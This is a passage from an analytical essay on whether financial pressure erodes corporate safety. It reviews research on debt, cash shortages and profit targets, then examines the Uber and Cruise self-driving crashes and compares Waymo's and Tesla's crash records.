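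The 60% figure is far larger than the 8–12% that Cohn and Wardlaw estimated for injuries, and it should be treated with caution because the accident counts come from newspapers and censorship tightened during the period. Reported accidents fell overall after 2013, so the figure could partly reflect that accidents at polluting plants were harder to hide. Chen and colleagues found similar results for accidents with no more than three deaths, and when they added official records, which somewhat reduces this concern.

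The law could also have made plants more dangerous without leaving them short of money, for instance if they rushed to make up lost production after a forced closure. A chemical plant in Xiangshui paid ten environmental fines and was closed for four months before it reopened in 2018. About six months later it exploded, killing 78 people. Either a shortage of money or rushed production could explain the explosion.

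### Debt and pressure from lenders

Debt uses up cash in interest payments and makes further borrowing harder. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, when a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which is some evidence that injuries weren't causing the debt. They note that the effect is larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a penalty reduces injuries. But cash flow and cash balances stopped predicting injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Without the three sudden shocks, their evidence that cash shortages lead to injuries would come mainly from debt.

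British manufacturers show a similar link. *Debt-laden firms are more likely to risk work safety* (2020) describes research by Mark Pagell, Di Fan and colleagues on more than 4,000 of these companies. A 20% increase in debt was associated with a roughly equal rise in breaches of health and safety rules. Fan said that companies taking out loans used the money to raise output, which put workers at risk. If so, a lack of cash doesn't fully explain the breaches, because these companies had borrowed money and spent it on production instead of safety.

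Filer and Golbe (2003) found nearly the opposite. In their study of 13 American industries, plants whose companies had more debt were safer when profit margins were low. Debt may force managers to run plants more efficiently, which may also make the plants safer. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that Filer and Golbe did not compare each company with itself over time. They add that Filer and Golbe counted violations found by inspectors, but a company can cut training or supervision, and hurt more people, without breaking a rule that inspectors check. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to treat debt as a simple measure of danger.

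Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied what happens when a company breaks the conditions of a loan. For example, a loan might require a company to keep its short-term assets above 1.5 times its short-term debts. A company at 1.51 is much like one at 1.49, but the second has broken the condition, so its lenders can demand early repayment. The method, called regression discontinuity, compares companies on either side of the limit. If safety violations jump at the limit while other factors change smoothly across it, the breach is probably the cause.

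Among 2,049 American companies from 2000 to 2017, safety violations were 22% higher in the year after a breach, and 25% higher when the comparison was limited to companies within 20% of the breach threshold. The increase was clear at companies with no credit rating or with above-average debt. Heavily unionised companies showed no significant increase.

I doubt the comparison is as clean as the method requires. Among companies near the breach threshold, those in breach averaged 0.38 violations over the following year and the others 0.16. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute only 0.08 of that 0.22 gap to the breach itself, so the two groups seem to have differed in other important ways. Managers who see a breach coming can sometimes adjust the accounts to avoid it. The violations are also enforcement cases, so they depend partly on where inspectors go and which workers complain, although a separate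 survey of injuries gave similar results.

If the finding holds, it is evidence that shifting risk onto lenders isn't the main problem. If it were, tighter control by lenders should make a company more cautious, but here safety got worse. Lenders want their money back, and cutting staff or maintenance can help a company repay them.

Debt may have a different effect once a company is nearly insolvent. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues that found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Those airlines may have been gambling for resurrection, or they may have been unable to pay for maintenance.

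### Only just reaching a profit target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. An airline 30% above or below its target would therefore have about a fifth fewer accidents than one exactly on target.

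Madsen's data included 915 accidents, from fatal crashes to a plane struck by a baggage cart, and the pattern held when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents. He doubted that managers consciously cut safety to meet a target, but thought people take risks to reach a goal "even if they don't realize they're doing it." He described the safest airlines as those doing much better or much worse than in their own recent past, so he probably inferred each airline's target from its past results, and its managers may have had a different one.

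Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used the profit forecasts that stock-market analysts publish, which are easier targets to observe. A company's shares can fall sharply when it misses a forecast. eBay's fell 22% after its quarterly profit came in one cent below the forecast (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, 2017). Companies that meet a forecast exactly, or beat it by a cent or two, are more likely than others to have strained to do so.

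Caskey and Ozel studied 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat the earnings forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication, puts the difference at 5–15% after controlling for other factors. Caskey and Ozel also found that employees had heavier workloads at the companies that met or just beat the forecast, and that these companies spent unusually little on things managers could easily postpone.

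This comparison probably understates the effect of chasing a target. Some companies meet the forecast by luck, and others try hard to meet it but miss, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Under-reporting could shrink it further, since a manager willing to make profits look better might also leave injuries unreported.

Attention from the stock market doesn't always harm workers, though. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts' targets may tempt managers to cut corners, but analysts may also notice when managers do.

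### Where the results agree and conflict

| Study | Measure of finances | Measure of safety | What the result fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Last year's profit margin | Airline accidents and incidents | Cash shortage at smaller airlines, with a puzzle over working capital |
| Cohn and Deryugina | Cash flow and sudden changes in it | Spills | Cash shortage |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt and sudden changes in cash | Workplace injuries | Cash shortage |
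| Chen and colleagues | Cost of obeying a new law | Accidents in the news | Cash shortage, if the law had no other effect on safety |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Broken loan conditions | Official safety violations | Cash shortage or pressure from lenders |
| Pagell and colleagues | Debt | Breaches of safety rules | A push for output, perhaps with a cash shortage |
| Filer and Golbe | Debt and profit margin | Official safety violations | Conflicts with a simple cash shortage |
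| Madsen | Distance from a profit target | Airline accidents and incidents | Target-chasing |
| Caskey and Ozel | Distance from analysts' forecasts | Workplace injuries | Target-chasing |

The findings conflict most over airlines that are doing very badly. Madsen's results put these airlines among the safest, but they should be among the most dangerous if a lack of cash makes airlines unsafe. Madsen thinks earlier researchers contradicted one another because they looked for a steady rise or fall in safety as profits grew, when the real pattern is that risk peaks at middling profits.

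That may be part of it, but Madsen and Rose also measured different things. An airline that always earns a 1% margin is poor by Rose's measure but on target by Madsen's. An airline whose margin falls from 12% to 6% is far below target but still has money for maintenance. Both findings could be right if low profits make an airline somewhat less safe over the years, while having a target within reach makes any airline less safe for a while. Airlines in deep financial trouble might also fly less or be inspected more closely.

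Caskey and Ozel's result is easier to reconcile with the cash studies. They found fewer injuries at companies that missed their forecast than at companies that just met it, but a profitable company can miss its forecast by two cents without running short of cash.

I find the evidence for cash shortage more convincing than the evidence for target-chasing, because it includes sudden changes in cash that companies didn't choose. The evidence for target-chasing consists of correlations, although two quite different kinds of data show the same pattern.

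### Do the results apply to companies that lose money by design?

The main limitation is that most of these companies were mature businesses, and the ones with weak finances were short of cash. The cash-shortage studies therefore give little reason to expect a company like Waymo to take more safety risk while its parent covers its losses.

The spill study comes closest to including companies of this kind. Average cash flow in its sample was −12% of assets, although the median was +6%, so some companies were using up cash very fast. But Cohn and Deryugina don't separate companies with willing investors from those without, and many of the companies using cash fastest may not have handled anything that could spill.

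They did find that spills rose with sales growth and with a company's market value relative to its assets, a rough measure of investors' expectations for its future. They argue that growth competes with prevention for scarce cash. In their model, better prospects reduce spending on prevention only because each extra dollar from outside investors costs more than the last. Rapid growth might also cause spills in other ways, such as through inexperienced staff. By contrast, Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1992 study of trucking by Beard in which companies with higher share valuations had fewer violations at roadside inspections.

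The evidence on target-chasing probably applies better to companies betting on automation, because a company with years of cash can still be desperate to launch by a certain date. But a quarterly forecast is a small, regular target, while the launch of a driverless taxi or a new drug may determine most of a company's value. Caskey and Ozel's study also looked at injuries to employees, who can ask for higher pay or quit, which pedestrians near a driverless taxi can't do.

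Many small airlines entered the American market after 1978. Rose's review found that in most studies of total accidents they did no worse than established airlines, although critics had feared that they would cut corners to survive. Evans put the new airlines' accident rate at less than half that of established ones, and suggested that closer scrutiny by regulators might be the reason.

However, Barnett and Higgins (1989) calculated that a passenger's risk of death between 1979 and 1986 was 1 in 870,000 flights on the new jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. Only three of the 19 newcomers had a fatal accident, and each had one, so this gap rests on very few events. It may also be due to inexperience rather than money. In another study that Rose describes, newcomers had nearly four times as many pilot-error accidents per departure as the established national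 airlines, and Rose's own data linked experience to fewer fatal accidents.

If the gap in deaths is real, a count of mostly non-fatal accidents can hide a large difference in the risk of death. This also matters for self-driving cars.

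## What went wrong at the self-driving programmes of Uber and Cruise?

The two best-documented safety failures in the self-driving industry happened at Uber in 2018 and at Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in 2023. In both cases investigators read internal records and interviewed staff, so there is evidence about managers' decisions as well as the crashes. Uber was losing a lot of money at the time, while GM was profitable.

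### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. This timeline comes from the car's data, as published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

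| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
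| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path and too late to steer around, but it held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

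The pause at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited one second before any emergency braking. The operator was meant to take over during that second, but the car gave her no warning that it had started. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of it, the software did not brake hard merely to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Had it reached the software's maximum braking force immediately, at 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. (A separate limit on how quickly the braking could build up would have prevented that too.)

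The Volvo came with automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the factory braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British laboratory that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the factory system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem by moving its radars to a different frequency.

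That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log the software's mistakes. It then gave both jobs to one person. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But people are very bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and a second person in the car might have noticed the danger or the phone. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage. Even so, it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in the previous year.

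Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager for its road tests. The head of operations filled that role alongside other duties and had no experience of safety management. Uber did have an engineering team working on system safety, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. None of its 19 findings mentions money or a deadline.

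### Deadlines and losses at Uber

The evidence about money comes mostly from journalists. Fortune (2017) reported that investors' belief in self-driving cars partly supported Uber's $68 billion valuation. In 2016 Uber projected a fleet of 75,000 autonomous vehicles in 13 cities by 2022, according to court documents described in FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019*.

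Uber was losing money and was partly capability-dependent, but it wasn't about to run out of cash. The prospectus for its 2019 stock-market listing gave an operating loss of $4.1 billion for 2017. Its operations used $1.4 billion in cash that year, and it ended the year with $4.4 billion, enough for about three years at that rate.

The self-driving unit was less secure. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing it, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, which cites the New York Times. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails, found that the unit's leaders feared cancellation and were preparing a demonstration ride for Khosrowshahi in about April 2018 and a public demonstration at the end of the year. Uber also planned to open a driverless service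 in Arizona by December, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

In November 2017, the product team set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for the year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

According to the email, Uber disabled the brakes for safety reasons. The engineers thought a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash if the operator was slow to take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be technically reasonable in software that often raises false alarms. Some employees believed the brakes were disabled to give Uber's boss a smooth ride, while others blamed teams that didn't tell one another what they had switched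 off. The target is documented, but its influence on the braking decision is an inference from the timing.

The evidence about the second operator is better. Uber told the NTSB that using one person per car let it run more test vehicles, though it added that a new tablet had made logging easier. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles two drivers could cover. Uber treated miles driven as a measure of progress, and later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". The self-driving unit also paid some employees bonuses for reaching milestones, though Uber said that only a few people received them and that it had since abolished them.

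Staff had objected to the change. Fortune (2018) reported that Robbie Miller, who managed the self-driving truck operation, emailed senior managers a few days before the crash to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents". He said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he also proposed putting the second person back in each car.

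Uber could probably have afforded the precautions. Business Insider's sources said the self-driving unit spent between $600 million and about $1 billion a year and paid senior engineers more than $400,000, so it had the money to hire a safety manager. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. If each cost $60,000 a year, doubling their number would have added about $15 million a year, or 2.5% of the lower spending figure.

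Pressure to catch up fits the evidence better. Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California, according to 12 News. The roads and perhaps the counting rules differed, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. Uber had plenty of cash, but the project's managers still had a reason to gamble because they stood to lose the project if they couldn't show progress.

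The threat of closure may have eased by March. ABC15, citing the New York Times, reported that Uber's leaders left a meeting days before the crash convinced that they should continue. But the unit had cut the second operator and the emergency braking months before that meeting.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise described this second collision as unavoidable. The car stopped, but its software had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one, so it then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

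Much of Cruise's trouble came from what it told regulators after the crash. The next day, its staff held video calls with federal and California officials. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that later investigated Cruise's response, the staff tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the car drag the pedestrian. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

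Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents for its report on the Cruise accident (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude to regulators, but found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*). It also found that executives were preoccupied with correcting press stories that blamed Cruise's car, rather than the hit-and-run driver, for starting the accident.

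Cruise paid for this investigation. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm that conducted it had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The report therefore can't establish whether GM was pressing Cruise to expand.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its written account of the crash had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal with federal prosecutors that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports, and California's utilities regulator had imposed a $112,500 penalty.

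These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise lost every seven hours in 2023, when GM reported an adjusted operating loss of $2.7 billion for the unit. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run a driverless service in its main market.

### Was Cruise under financial pressure?

Cruise had enough cash in October 2023, as GM was still funding it and made a net profit of $10.1 billion that year. But investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion in 2021, and GM had told its shareholders that the unit might bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023, California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise had to offer the same service in many more cities to justify its valuation.

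Cruise therefore had a strong incentive to protect its permits, and admitting that a car had dragged someone might put them at risk. But this is only a possible motive. No known Cruise document is like Uber's "bad experience" target in tying a commercial goal to a particular safety decision or to what staff told regulators. Quinn Emanuel did document a concern about Cruise's image as a motive, and that concern might have been partly commercial.

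Deliberate concealment would also have been strange, because Cruise had tried to show officials the video and other agencies were likely to compare what they had been told. Bad judgement explains Cruise's conduct at least as well as an attempt to save the permits. Investigators also did not trace the software's mistake about the side impact to a deadline or a tight budget.

Financial pressure is easier to see in GM's later decision to stop funding robotaxis, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for its ordinary cars. It could have afforded to continue, but its managers decided that robotaxis were no longer worth the cost.

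### What the companies changed

Uber stopped all its road tests after the crash and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in every car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second delay and set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

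Uber did all this while still losing money, with an operating loss of $3.0 billion in 2018 and its stock-market listing a few months away. Its finances had improved a little, but its precautions had changed far more. After a death, careful testing had become a condition of returning to the road. Pennsylvania introduced guidance for self-driving tests in July 2018, partly in response to the crash, and Uber obtained a permit under it. The unit still faced deadlines, and Business Insider reported that its leaders heard in September that they needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020.

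Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it went back to testing with people behind the wheel, but GM ended the robotaxi programme before Cruise resumed driverless rides for the public.

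### Bad management, inexperience or weak rules?

The main rival explanation is that both companies were badly run. GM itself blamed poor leadership at Cruise (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). For Cruise, this is probably the best explanation on the available evidence, since it accounts for the muddled disclosures without assuming financial pressure.

Employees at Uber also described infighting, duplicated work and a leader who knew hardware better than software. 4brad's commentary *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* puts most of the blame on poor safety-driver practice, because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes and a good operator has to catch them. That is persuasive about the immediate cause, but Uber weakened this safeguard by no longer keeping two people in each car, to test with more cars. Bad management and commercial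 pressure are therefore hard to separate, though a better manager might have kept the second person despite the same deadlines.

Inexperience played some part at Uber, whose self-driving unit was only three years old. But Uber hired safety specialists with more than 20 years' experience once it decided it needed them.

Two crashes also can't show how often financial pressure leads to carelessness, because Uber and Cruise are famous for having crashed. By January 2019, 62 developers had permission to test self-driving cars in California with a person on board. A fair comparison would have to include developers that faced similar pressure and kept their precautions.

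Weak rules help to explain why nobody stopped Uber. Arizona did not require it to apply for permission or submit a safety plan, and a company document listed a "favorable regulatory environment" among the reasons for testing there, according to Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. But the rules didn't make Uber drop the second operator, and Waymo was testing in the same area under the same rules. California was much stricter, and Cruise still failed to tell state officials about the dragging, though the state was able to suspend Cruise's permits within weeks. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test there exactly as Uber had.

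## How do the safety records of Waymo and Tesla compare?

Uber sold its self-driving unit and GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business, but Waymo and Tesla are still expanding. Waymo loses money, though Alphabet can easily cover the losses. Tesla makes a small profit, but most of its value probably depends on self-driving technology it hasn't yet delivered. Waymo should have the worse safety record if losing money makes a company careless, while Tesla probably should if depending on undelivered technology does.

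### Waymo against human drivers

The best evidence on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in those miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60–75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

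Crashes involving automated cars and crashes involving human drivers are hard to count in the same way. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Until June 2025, this included almost any physical contact, whereas people don't report roughly half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 of the 372 crashes that Waymo's driverless cars had on public roads.

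That judgement is subjective, and the companies write the descriptions. But Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes belonged in the count. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes that the researchers rejected as too minor had involved the police. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

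The roads weren't identical either. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways for both groups, but they compared Waymo's cars in San Francisco with human drivers across a wider area that includes Oakland. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can tell how much this affects the comparison. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which lowers the injury rate regardless of how well the software drives.

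The study can't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

Some critics also think the comparison sets too low a standard, as in Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept this, and say that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe". They judged that Waymo's car was not the main cause of 54 of its 64 crashes, but a car can drive badly without being the main cause of a crash. The engineer Missy Cummings, quoted in the truckers' magazine Land Line, says competent city drivers learn to expect other people's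 common mistakes, such as opening a car door into traffic, while driverless cars have hit those doors.

In Austin, Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles, 3% more than the human rate of 3.48. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the difference as 4%. But Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

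### How often Tesla's robotaxis crash

Tesla's software drives under three kinds of supervision. Customers who use the version called Full Self-Driving (FSD) in their own cars have to watch the road. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car. Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026.

The most recent count of Tesla robotaxi crashes is in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company. It uses federal crash reports up to September 2026, which include 19 crashes with a monitor on board and 24 without. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles. The available mileage for the monitored cars is older. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January.

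| Driving | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | About 2 million | 12 (7.7–18) |
| Tesla robotaxis, monitored, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | 17.5 (9.6–29) |
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–24, all crashes in the IIHS sample | 372 | 50 million | 7.4 (6.7–8.2) |
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–24, only those serious enough to report to police | 64 | 50 million | 1.3 (1.0–1.6) |
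| Human drivers, 2021–24, police-reported | 901,525 | 222 billion | 4.06 |

The ranges account only for random variation, and they are valid only if the mileage is right and crashes are independent. Tesla's entire driverless mileage is about what Waymo's cars drove each week in October 2025, according to NHTSA (2025).

Tesla's 12 is more fairly compared with Waymo's 7.4 than with its 1.3, because nobody has removed the trivial crashes from Tesla's count. Tesla's reports include hitting a pothole at 5 mph and touching an SUV at 0.4 mph, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Tesla's rate is about 60% higher than the 7.4, and its count might have been higher under the old reporting rules, which were narrowed just before its service began. But Teoh and colleagues first dropped about a quarter of all reports, mostly because the incident happened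 off public roads, wasn't really a crash, or happened while a human was driving. If a quarter of Tesla's reports were also dropped, its rate would fall to about 9, and chance alone could explain the remaining gap.

Journalists have often compared Tesla's robotaxis with human drivers instead. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* (2026) put their crash rate at four times the human rate, based on 14 crashes in 800,000 miles and Tesla's estimate that people have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Others put it at eight or nine times, using a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, but EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) points out that this rate counts only crashes reported to the police. Even the fourfold figure is doubtful, because the same method would put Waymo's crash rate, based on 372 crashes, at 1.7 times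 the human rate, whereas the IIHS study found Waymo much safer than human drivers.

Only 17% of Waymo's driverless crashes were serious enough to count in that study. If the share for Tesla is between 17% and 100%, its driverless cars have between 2 and 12 such crashes per million miles. Austin's human drivers have 3.5, so Tesla's driverless cars could be safer than people or considerably more dangerous.

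Motorhead describes a late-summer surge in driverless crashes, from three a month to nine in August and six in September. But mileage was also growing very fast. On 22 July, Tesla reported just over 380,000 driverless miles. There had been six to nine crashes by then, or 16 to 24 per million miles. Over the next 1.6 million miles, the rate was 9 to 11 per million. With numbers this small, the improvement might be luck, but the driverless figures give no sign that the cars were getting worse.

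### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla said on its July earnings call that those 380,000 miles had passed with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). There had been at least six crashes, so the claim depends on what counts as notable. Even if nobody was hurt, that would be weak evidence of safety, because cars with the same injury rate as Austin's human drivers would have had a 58% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

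Tesla also claims that cars using FSD have a ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. This figure covers customers who are supposed to take over when the software makes a mistake, so it measures the driver and the software together, not how the software would do alone. Motorhead argues that Tesla's methods also leave out some crashes in which FSD was on.

Federal reports show 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which a Tesla's driver-assistance software was engaged and an airbag inflated, about 170% more than a year earlier. Active FSD subscriptions rose only 67%. Subscribers may be driving further with the software on, and city streets now make up 42% of FSD miles, up from 36%. But Motorhead finds that even Tesla's own reports show a shorter distance between collisions. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three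 more fatal crashes in federal filings, but redactions limit what outsiders can learn about them.

### Sensors, safety monitors and disclosure

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and, unlike those of other developers, do not use lidar, which measures distances with laser light and works in the dark. Leaving it out makes each car cheaper, which helps a company hoping to build robotaxis in huge numbers. But Tesla could afford the sensors. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. If leaving out lidar is a mistake, lack of cash is a poor explanation for it. No one has shown how many of Tesla's crashes lidar would have prevented.

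Tesla has also moved much faster. Google started in 2009 the project that became Waymo, and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. Waymo drove fewer than a million driverless miles in its first three years of service. Tesla began removing monitors seven months after opening its service, and drove twice that distance in a little over eight months. Five of the 14 crashes in monitored cars happened in December and January, just before Tesla began removing the monitors. Tesla later dropped an 11 p.m. curfew on its Austin robotaxis and now offers rides around the clock.

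Tesla removed the safety monitors after about 800,000 miles of robotaxi service, too few to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. Moving fast wasn't necessarily careless, because Tesla had years of data from customers' cars and a company starting in 2025 could use much better AI than Waymo had in 2015.

When a Tesla robotaxi gets stuck, a remote employee can steer it. Motorhead found five crashes during remote steering, three of them since January. Two of the five crash reports did not mark that a remote operator was involved. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, mentions such a crash. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests for help that the car sends instead of driving it, which can also go wrong.

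Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, which made the IIHS study possible, while Tesla gives only occasional totals. In February 2026, a report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) found that Tesla was the only operator to withhold every description of its automated cars' crashes as confidential business information. By November, Motorhead could draw on descriptions of some of these crashes, so Tesla had become less secretive. Other companies were less open than the February report implied, since Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions they read from 2021–24.

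### Recalls and federal investigations

Waymo's worst documented failure involves school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while children were still boarding. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and asked Waymo not to operate when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied. Waymo updated its software by mid-November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

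The update didn't solve the problem. Two months after Waymo thought it had fixed the fault, it was still operating during the school run. At 7:55 on a January morning, another of its cars stopped for an Austin school bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

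In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

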